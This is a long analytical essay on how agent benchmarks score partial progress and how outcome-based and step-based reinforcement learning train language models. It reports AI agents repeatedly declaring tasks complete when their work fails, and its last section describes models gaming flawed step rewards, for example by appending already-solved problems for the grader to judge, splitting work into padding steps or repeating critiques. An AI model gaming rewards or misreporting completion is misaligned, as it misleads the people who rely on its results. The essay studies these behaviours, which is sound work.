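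*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, covers office and creative work on a computer desktop. In a typical task, the agent files an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, fills in an old-fashioned web form, and has to notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. Each of the 108 tasks has 27.25 checkpoints on average, which the agent may reach in any order. Two people completed every task to check that it was possible and that the checkpoints covered the main work. The developers also looked for ways to earn points without doing what the user asked. In their example, a user wants the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would pass.

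### Where failed attempts end

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (July 2026) tested 17 models on each of 46 tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes. Of the 782 attempts, 50 (6.4%) scored at least 0.95, which Li and colleagues counted as success, and 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05. The other 491 (62.8%) fell in between, where there would be almost no scores if agents either solved a task or made almost no progress. Ninety attempts scored between 0.75 and 0.95, almost twice as many as succeeded.

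The success rate is low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They repeatedly ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on candidate tasks, adjusted them until they were hard but still solvable, and kept 46 out of 120. Their threshold for partial progress is also generous, since an attempt that scores 0.06 meets it.

They then ranked the models twice, by the share of tasks solved and by average score. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.74, where 1 means they agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Li and colleagues conclude that finishing tasks and making sustained progress are different aspects of performance. But some of the disagreement is probably because the models solved so few tasks. Grok 4.5 solved 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each. The remaining 14 models solved between zero and three, so a single lucky success could move a model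 several places. The average score separates these models better. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both solved none, but Kimi averaged 0.25, with five near-misses, and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10.

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 also complete few tasks but earn a good deal of partial credit. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two because a completed task always scores 100%. The first three models could issue several commands at once, while the others issued one at a time.

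| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score | Average score on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

The averages hide many complete failures. In a closer study of the agents' behaviour, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, Opus 4.7 on 31% and MiniMax M3 on 45%. Completion rates also fell on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the chained-steps rule.

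The results in *Beyond pass@1* look more like Tao's picture. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models whose weights anyone can download. On the longest tasks, which take a person at least two hours, the models succeeded in 53% of attempts and had an average partial score of 0.59, so failed attempts must have earned only about 13% of the credit on average. Khanal and colleagues write that the gap between the success rate and the partial score widens as tasks get longer, but in their averages it grows from 0.05 on the shortest tasks to 0.10 on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, then shrinks to 0.06 on the longest.

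Scoring may explain part of the difference between this study and OSWorld 2.0. An agent has fewer chances to earn points with three to six large subtasks than with 27 small checkpoints. Khanal and colleagues also ended an attempt if the agent repeated the same command three times within six steps, so it had no chance to recover. Failed agents often complete part of a task, but how often depends on the tasks and how finely they are divided.

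### Progress within a single attempt

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded agents' work every 30 minutes to see when they earned points and whether they later lost any, which can't be determined from a final score. This second version, from October 2026, corrects faults in the original 46 tasks, adds 31 new ones and gives the agents three hours. Fifteen models produced 1,145 scored attempts, of which 192 (16.8%) scored at least 0.95. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did so on 37 of the 77 tasks.

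Li and colleagues compared half-hour scores with final scores in 693 attempts, and found that the average rose from 0.29 to 0.43. Scores rose by more than 0.05 after the first half hour in 267 attempts, and 60 attempts reached 0.95 only after that point. Sixty-five attempts ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these losses came in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a position or an agent can overwrite something it needed. At least 361 attempts, slightly more than half, ended within 0.05 of their half-hour score.

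These figures contradict the simplest trial-and-error account, in which a failed try leaves nothing behind. An agent's files remain while it works, and gains were about four times as common as losses. Even among unsuccessful attempts at the original tasks, which never reached a score of 0.95, every model's average was higher after three hours than after one.

But a score can rise without later work building on earlier work. If an agent wrote a new program every half hour and kept whichever version did best on the visible examples, its score would probably rise too. The agents' command logs are some evidence against this explanation, because attempts with more file editing tended to score higher and those with long streaks of repeated commands lower. However, these statistics mainly separated solved tasks from unsolved ones. Among 800 attempts that used the full three hours and failed, they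 didn't reliably indicate which had got further.

Late successes are even weaker evidence of cumulative progress. After the first hour, agents achieved 42% of their successes, but blind tries with a constant chance of success would also produce some late ones. A model can also succeed late because its steps are slow. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step and often solved tasks late, although it needed fewer steps to solve them than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

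The second version also gave agents help that users often can't. When an agent declared a task complete, the test software checked the work and sent the agent back to continue if the work failed. On the tasks each never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared itself finished 24 times on average, and MiniMax M3 did so 58 times. An agent can therefore keep most of its work and use trial and error on the rest within a single attempt, and the score at each checkpoint doesn't separate the two.

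### One experiment attempted by twelve models

These benchmarks compare recent models with one another, so they can't show whether partial scores rose for years before anyone saw a completed task. An AI safety researcher looked for such a rise by giving the same task to 12 OpenAI models released over about three years, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6.

The task was to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The judge, a small neural network, must recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. Two players, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, take turns revealing pixels, and the judge then picks the winner. The players choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that have turned out well. A correct program must therefore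 train a judge that can work with very few pixels and run the game properly.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define a digit classifier, but it failed to train the classifier on a few pixels, had the players move at random, or made some other basic mistake. GPT-4 got neither half of the program right. GPT-4 Turbo often wrote empty placeholder functions for the hard parts, and GPT-4o did the same or got the search wrong. o1 was the first model to build a real search tree and a working debate, which it did in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

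Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to complete the whole task, so a record of whole-task success alone would make the ability seem to have appeared suddenly. But the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

Exact-match scoring produced the same pattern in arithmetic. By the chained-steps rule, a model that meets 11.2 of the 14 requirements on average would meet all of them only 4% of the time, and one that averages 13.3 would do so 49% of the time.

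The evidence is thin, however. It consists of 36 attempts at one task, all by models from one developer, and the person who made the argument also wrote the checklist and counted the results. The 2018 paper was already public, so later models may have been trained on more discussion of it, or on code for it. Each model also started afresh, so GPT-5 did not continue from GPT-4's unfinished program, and the result is about improvement from one model to the next.

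### The 32-step network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a similar sequence on a longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average and all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

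Before Mythos, no model completed the whole task on this network, although the best was getting halfway. Evaluators therefore had warning from the step count, but not from the pass rate, that models were getting closer to finishing. AISI also found that models completed more steps when allowed to process more text, up to the limit it tested. This fits the gains within single attempts on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

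Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so for the overall average to be 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18. Its unfinished attempts therefore got only slightly further than the average attempt by Opus 4.6, and most of its lead came from the three that finished. One possible explanation is that some steps in the middle are hard and the rest are comparatively easy after that, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

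The chained-steps rule assumes that every step is equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failed step. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which under this rule implies a success rate of about 95% per step and a finishing rate of about 22%. It finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time if the rule held. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a finishing rate of about 46%, but it finished only 30% of its attempts. These shortfalls could be chance, since each model had only ten attempts, but a forecaster who had applied the rule to Opus 4.6 would have expected the first complete success too early.

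### What a partial score can hide

Evaluators choose the unit they use to measure progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same network but groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. An agent that stops after 16 steps has completed half the steps, but it may have completed more or less than half the milestones, depending on how the steps are grouped.

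The chained-steps rule also cannot predict completion from an average partial score. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance at each of the 27 checkpoints in an average OSWorld 2.0 task, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. The checkpoints it passes are concentrated in certain tasks, because some tasks are easy for it throughout and because one correct decision can satisfy many checkpoints at once. Two agents with the same average score can therefore have very different chances of finishing a task.

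Published scores are hard to compare because test conditions differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports both kinds of score on OSWorld 2.0 but uses only the 82 tasks that run offline, and it counts one task with a failed setup as a zero. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks but lets its agent type commands in a terminal, while most of the official agents work only through the graphical interface.

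Some points are also harder to earn than others. Khanal and colleagues ordered their subtasks from simplest to hardest, so a score of one half can mean that the harder half remains. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% using about 37,000 output tokens per task, while Opus 4.8 scored five points higher using about 225,000. But agents sometimes fail early subtasks too. In the longest tasks of *Beyond pass@1*, a quarter of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts ended before it had completed the first subtask, compared with 1% in the shortest tasks.

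Finishing a task may be a separate skill from making partial progress on it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score on OSWorld 2.0, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. Opus 4.7 also had a partial score of about 49% whether it issued commands one at a time or several at a time, but it completed 13.9% of tasks with single commands and 18.2% with several. The second difference is about five tasks, which could be luck.

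*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computing raises partial credit rather than the number of tasks completed, but its figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and led by more than seven points in tasks completed, but only about five in partial score. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

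Much of the skill of finishing a task seems to be checking one's own work. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 put less than 7% of their effort into recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, seven models stopped working on the same set of legal cases with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. In the second version, 92% of declarations that a task was complete came from attempts that never passed.

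Still, failed attempts usually lack more than the last step. Li and colleagues found that 79% of 660 unsolved attempts from the first version had run out of time, with average scores of 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. In the second version, 24 of the 77 tasks were not solved by any model, and on nine of those no model scored above 0.2. Most of the nine required an agent to find and repair faults in an existing analysis, and were hard because they involved long stretches of debugging.

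A partial result is not always useful. One task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is a game of chess against an engine that plays better than any human, and the score depends on how long the agent survives before checkmate. Lasting longer takes some skill, but a slower loss is not partial progress toward a win. In the debate experiment, one of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the lying player's turns, which made the two players cooperate. The program ran and met most of the requirements, but its results would have been worthless as a study of debate.

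Other partial results are clearly useful. A programmer who knows why a database is slow has less left to do, and can check the diagnosis without waiting for the repair. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, between 83% and 99% of each model's estimated cost went to tasks it never solved. Whether that money was wasted depends on whether a person or a later session could use the unfinished work, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

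Finally, all these scores depend on a list of stages that somebody wrote in advance. The agents get the instructions but not the list, so they have to work out the stages themselves. Their partial scores are therefore some evidence against Tao's complaint that AI tools are poor at identifying intermediate stages. But the graders can credit only stages that a person has anticipated, in tasks with a known solution. On an open problem, an agent's unfinished work may contain a useful stage that no one recognises, or many steps that don't lead to a solution.

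## Learning from rewards given only for finished tasks

Writing such lists of stages for thousands of training tasks is often too expensive, and outcome reward doesn't require them. Training on outcome reward alone is the plainest form of trial and error on whole tasks, yet models trained this way improve a great deal, and a single training update shows how.

### One update, step by step

A common training procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier method, PPO, used a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt would go. GRPO drops the critic and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

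The model makes G attempts at a problem, and a verifier gives attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The procedure computes the group's average reward r̄ and standard deviation s, and assigns each attempt an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

It then changes the model's weights by a small amount in the direction

A₁∇log π(y₁) + … + A_G∇log π(y_G)

Here π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the text of attempt i, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the full version, which also limits how far one update can usefully shift any single token's probability and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

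Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct lemma in a failed proof becomes less likely and a pointless detour in a successful proof becomes more likely. But if proofs with the lemma succeed more often than proofs without it, the lemma's advantage is positive on average, and over many groups of attempts the model produces it more often. Outcome rewards can therefore build up a partial skill without anyone scoring it.

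If all G attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards don't change the model at all. (A small constant added to s prevents division by zero.) The same happens if every attempt succeeds. The model learns from a group only if it contains both successes and failures. For independent attempts with success probability p, all succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, which gives

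chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The table shows this chance for groups of 16. Its last column gives the most information that one pass or fail can carry.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group | Information in one result, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
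| 99% | 15% | 0.08 bits |

Larger groups help with hard problems. If a problem has a 0.1% success rate, a group of 256 attempts has a 23% chance of containing both successes and failures, but it takes sixteen times as much compute as a group of 16. A rare success also gets more weight. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.9, while each failure has an advantage of −0.26.

A model in training can therefore build on its successes, but it does not get better at a problem if it fails every attempt, however many it makes.

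### How much a pass or a fail can teach

The last column of the table comes from the formula for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome is in advance:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A verifier's result carries little information if the model almost always fails, because the failure is predictable.

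Patel used this bound in *bits per sample* to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training. In pre-training, the model sees the correct next token whatever it predicted. If it had given that token a probability of one in 100,000, the surprise is −log₂(1/100,000), or about 17 bits. Under reinforcement learning, it would guess a token and learn only whether the guess was right, gaining less than 0.0002 bits per guess on average. Patel adds that a model needs roughly the same amount of computation for each tenfold improvement in its pass rate. If so, a model that starts from scratch spends nearly all its training at pass rates where results carry almost no information.

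This comparison is somewhat uneven because the 17 bits are what the model learns from one surprising answer, while the entropy is an average over passes and fails. If a question has only two possible answers, being told "wrong" reveals the right one, so both kinds of training give the same information. Patel's formulas would still assign them 3.3 bits and 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10%. With 100,000 possible tokens, however, "wrong" rules out only one, so the two kinds of training do give different amounts of information.

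Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) extends the argument by taking the length of each attempt into account. Ord estimates that a token of pre-training text provides at most 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that length, a pass or fail provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour or two. He concludes that the move to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

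Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit of information about success at a task may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. He expects the main drawback to be narrowness. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming might likewise make models much stronger in those subjects but improve them little elsewhere. Patel has a related worry, that pass-or-fail grading gives a trick that happens to fit the problem the same reward as a general method. The trick turns up more often in early attempts, so training reinforces it until the model rarely tries anything else.

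*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that its author calls speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works much better than these figures suggest. Models often improve markedly within ten updates and may go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few thousand. The author suggests that this is because the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task. Pre-training supplies far more bits, but most are about incidental matters such as word choice, and they drown out the relevant ones. As evidence, the author notes that training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives a signal on every token.

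That evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the value of well-aimed bits, because the alternative also discards failed attempts, which GRPO uses to make mistakes less likely. And ten updates can involve thousands of attempts.

The essay and Patel agree that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is the most important point for the two accounts. According to the essay, this is why developers now add a stage called mid-training before reinforcement learning. In mid-training, the model learns to predict text that resembles the desired behaviour. On this view, most of the cumulative progress happens in pre-training and mid-training, and reinforcement learning refines the result.

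In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that developers need to use 10,000 times more computing power in reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing power when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on this are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

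### Does this training add skills or only reliability?

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that already sometimes succeed, it might never teach a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before such training, called base models, with the same models after it. They gave both versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solvable if any attempt succeeded. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

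The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

In one run, Yue and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using groups of eight attempts at each problem. After 450 updates, its success rate on a single attempt at those problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems outside the training set, the single-attempt success rate rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

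The problems that the two versions could solve also overlapped almost completely. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, another base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

A model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck.

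Yue and colleagues concluded that training with rewards only for finished tasks makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't add new ones. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. Reward training also makes a model's answers less varied, which partly explains why it solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. But it still solved fewer when the researchers made its output as random as the base model's.

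The measurements are convincing for these models, but the conclusion depends on what counts as a skill. Suppose training on short tasks raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90% without teaching the model any new kind of step. By the chained-steps rule, its success rate on a twenty-step task rises from one in a million to 12%. Pass@256 on that task rises from about 0.02% to practically 100%, so by Yue's measure the model has gained a new ability. More reliable steps can therefore produce new abilities, at least on long tasks, but most of Yue's problems have short solutions. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more training would change the result.

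*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) did report such a change after prolonged training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the clearest gains came on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model had done poorly. Sun and colleagues objected that such evidence usually comes from training on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and where it learned it. They built a set of programming tasks, called DELTA, to remove this ambiguity.

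One part of DELTA uses Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have been trained on solutions from the internet. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of 100 such puzzles and solved none. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, the model's average success rate on these puzzles is probably below one in 4,000.

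GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the mixed-group formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, a form of partial credit. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 updates with almost no complete solutions. From that point they switched back to a pass-or-fail reward, and complete solutions stayed below 1% of attempts for about 450 updates. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model went on to solve the whole family.

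Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, so the flat stretch covered roughly 350,000 attempts. The success rate then rose suddenly, partly because progress produces more mixed groups to learn from. As the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, these groups become about fifty times as common. The curve looks like the one for networks learning parity, but the success rate alone can't show whether the model was also accumulating partial progress internally.

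DELTA is strong evidence against the claim that a base model's abilities set a fixed limit. It also supports the accumulation account more than the trial-and-error one, because pass-or-fail rewards worked only after partial credit had raised the success rate above zero. The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

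### Whether separate skills combine

Training could also produce new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. Their published data include 500,000 training problems with single functions, 500,000 with pairs, and a test set in which the model must chain eight functions.

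Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions, and the skill carried over to a second task in which they never rewarded it for combinations, although it had to know that task's individual skills beforehand. When they trained the model to predict the next token on the same data, they found neither effect. In a summary of the work, they add that with more attempts, the gap between base and trained models narrows on easy problems, as Yue found, but widens on hard ones.

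DELTA includes a more practical version of this test. The model had to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container, and the training tasks introduced complications such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity one at a time. After 300 updates with a pass-or-fail reward, the model solved 60 to 70% of tasks for several combinations of these complications that it had never trained on, up from almost none. It did much worse on harder versions of the individual complications, with single-digit success rates on the hardest. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path exactly.

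An earlier mathematics test, *OMEGA* (2025), had a different result. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate skills but almost always failed on problems that required two of those skills together. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can often put two working modules side by side, while a proof may need a new step to connect two techniques.

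Two papers from 2026 suggest that combining skills is itself a skill that a model has to practise. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan's result.

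The two results might differ because training started with tasks of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues' data include pairs of functions, while *Select and Improve* began reinforcement learning with tasks of three parts. A model that has never combined anything may solve pairs often enough to produce some mixed groups, but almost never solve longer chains. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the arithmetic.

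*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. It recommends training on multi-step tasks with a verifier rather than only on isolated skills. Models trained this way do accumulate skill, but they seem to learn to combine skills by practicing whole tasks.

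### Ordering tasks by difficulty

A developer can keep the pass-or-fail reward and still give a model something like partial progress by choosing which tasks it attempts and when. If a model gets each step of a task right half the time, only about one in 65,000 groups of 16 attempts at a twenty-step task contains a success. On four-step tasks, the same model succeeds 6% of the time, and 64% of groups contain both successes and failures.

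So the developer starts with four-step tasks. Once the model gets 80% of steps right, it succeeds on ten-step tasks 11% of the time, and 84% of groups are mixed. Training on those tasks raises the share of steps it gets right to 90%. It then succeeds on twenty-step tasks 12% of the time, and 87% of groups are mixed. The verifier judges only finished tasks throughout, but the shorter tasks help the model learn the longer ones, just as the simpler terms of a staircase function help networks learn the more complex terms.

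The example assumes that skill at a step carries over from short tasks to long ones. If it does, this kind of ordering, called a curriculum, lets a model learn from tasks on which it would otherwise have learned nothing. Patel uses the same reasoning to explain why curricula are often essential in reinforcement learning but don't help much in pre-training, where the model learns something from every token from the start.

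In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a curriculum by giving the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorting the problems by when the first success came. They labelled problems solved on the first attempt "easy", those that needed between 33 and 256 attempts "frontier", and those with no success "beyond". A problem that takes about 100 attempts has a success rate of roughly 1%, so about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. A "beyond" problem would hardly ever produce such a group.

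Cai and colleagues began each round by training the model to predict the text of a teacher's worked solutions to only 20 problems, half from the frontier and half from just beyond it. They then ran ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties that included enough problems the model could solve. Afterwards they measured the model again and chose a harder range if it was ready. They ran three rounds with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

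Curriculum training raised the average pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points, in line with Yue's result. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts per problem. The curriculum models solved 226 of these, but the total number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so they must have failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

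This is the best evidence from 2026 that a curriculum can extend what a model can solve, but the main comparison adds the teacher's solutions and the ordering at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Yue had already found that a teacher's solutions expand the range of problems a model can solve. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO also did better than the curriculum on most measures, including single attempts at the largest problem set (46% against 34%).

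Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five base models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on a set of 500 problems, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model and problems. With 256 attempts, the two studies almost agree, at 94.1% and 96.2%. Differences in prompts or in how answers were marked could therefore account for much of a single-attempt score, and reinforcement learning may raise scores partly by teaching models to present answers correctly.

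Developers can also filter problems during training. A procedure called DAPO discards groups in which every attempt had the same result and draws new ones until it has enough mixed groups. In Yue's comparison, this took three to six times as many attempts per update as the other procedures. DAPO's single-attempt success rate on the training problems was 31%, against 26% for GRPO, but its lead on new problems was small. Filtering avoids updates that teach the model nothing, but it can't enable the model to solve problems that are beyond its ability.

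An easier task helps a model learn a harder one only if it exercises something the harder task needs. Sun and colleagues tried using easier puzzles instead of partial credit to teach a model the Manufactoria puzzles. After some basic training, one copy of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally hard. The first copy went on to master the target family, which also involves finding patterns, but the second copy's success rate stayed low. Sun and colleagues note that suitable easier tasks don't always exist.

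Games such as Go avoid this difficulty because a program can play against itself. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, so it wins about half its games and gets close to the maximum of one bit of information from each result. Patel cites this as one reason AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016, could discover strategies new to human players. A model learning to prove an unsolved theorem has no opponent of matching strength, so its trainers have to find easier problems that lead up to the theorem.

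## Learning from rewards for intermediate steps

When a model fails every attempt at a hard task, developers can train it on easier problems or reward it for completing intermediate steps of the hard task. Step rewards let the model learn from its failed attempts. With good step rewards, a model would build on partial progress during training, but models often find ways to earn the rewards without making progress.

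### Where step rewards come from

One way to reward intermediate steps is to have people mark them. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a second model, now called a process reward model, to predict the marks. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), performance was about 8% better than with a second model trained only on whether the final answers were right, a gain equivalent to using roughly eight times as much training compute. However, the second model judged solutions that another model had already written, so the result shows that step labels produce a better judge but doesn't show that a model learns more when its steps are rewarded.

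Labels of this kind take careful work by people who know the subject. Developers can avoid much of this work by estimating how each step changes the chance of eventual success. Suppose a model completes the task in 6 of 20 continuations from one point in an attempt, and in 12 of 20 from the point after its next step. That step apparently raised the chance of success from 30% to 60%. Running so many continuations is slow, so developers often train a critic to predict the chance from the outcomes of ordinary attempts. Either way, the estimates come from the outcomes of whole attempts. If the model never succeeds, the estimate is zero everywhere and no step earns a reward.

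On some tasks, a program can check what state the agent has reached, for example whether an alarm is set for six o'clock. This method requires a list of conditions that the program can test partway through the task, but it doesn't require any successful attempts.

Rewards for intermediate steps can measure whether a step is correct or whether it makes success more likely. A person marking correctness would reward a line of algebra that is correct but brings the solution no closer, whereas a good estimate of the chance of success would not rise.

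### How models exploit flawed step rewards

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports three exploits that appeared when a language model graded solutions during training. Some models ended their answers with problems they had already solved. The grader judged those instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell nearly to zero. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting each of the three correct steps into ten raises it to 97% without fixing the mistake. When another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into a single step, which earned a perfect score.

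A step reward can rise while results get worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of answers, and rewarded it partly for making the same points as human critics. At first the reward counted how many of the human points appeared, so the model wrote an excessive number of critiques. A second version also penalised surplus points, but late in training the model learned to repeat identical critiques, and its step reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

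*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra term in a reward gives the model something new to exploit. It also cites evidence that models which learn to exploit rewards in training may later misbehave in more serious ways, such as sabotage.

### Paying for changes in progress

Some exploits disappear if the reward depends on how far the task has advanced. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it switches off an alarm. It can earn any number of points by repeatedly switching the same alarm on and off. If it also loses a point whenever it switches the alarm back on, repeating the cycle earns it nothing.

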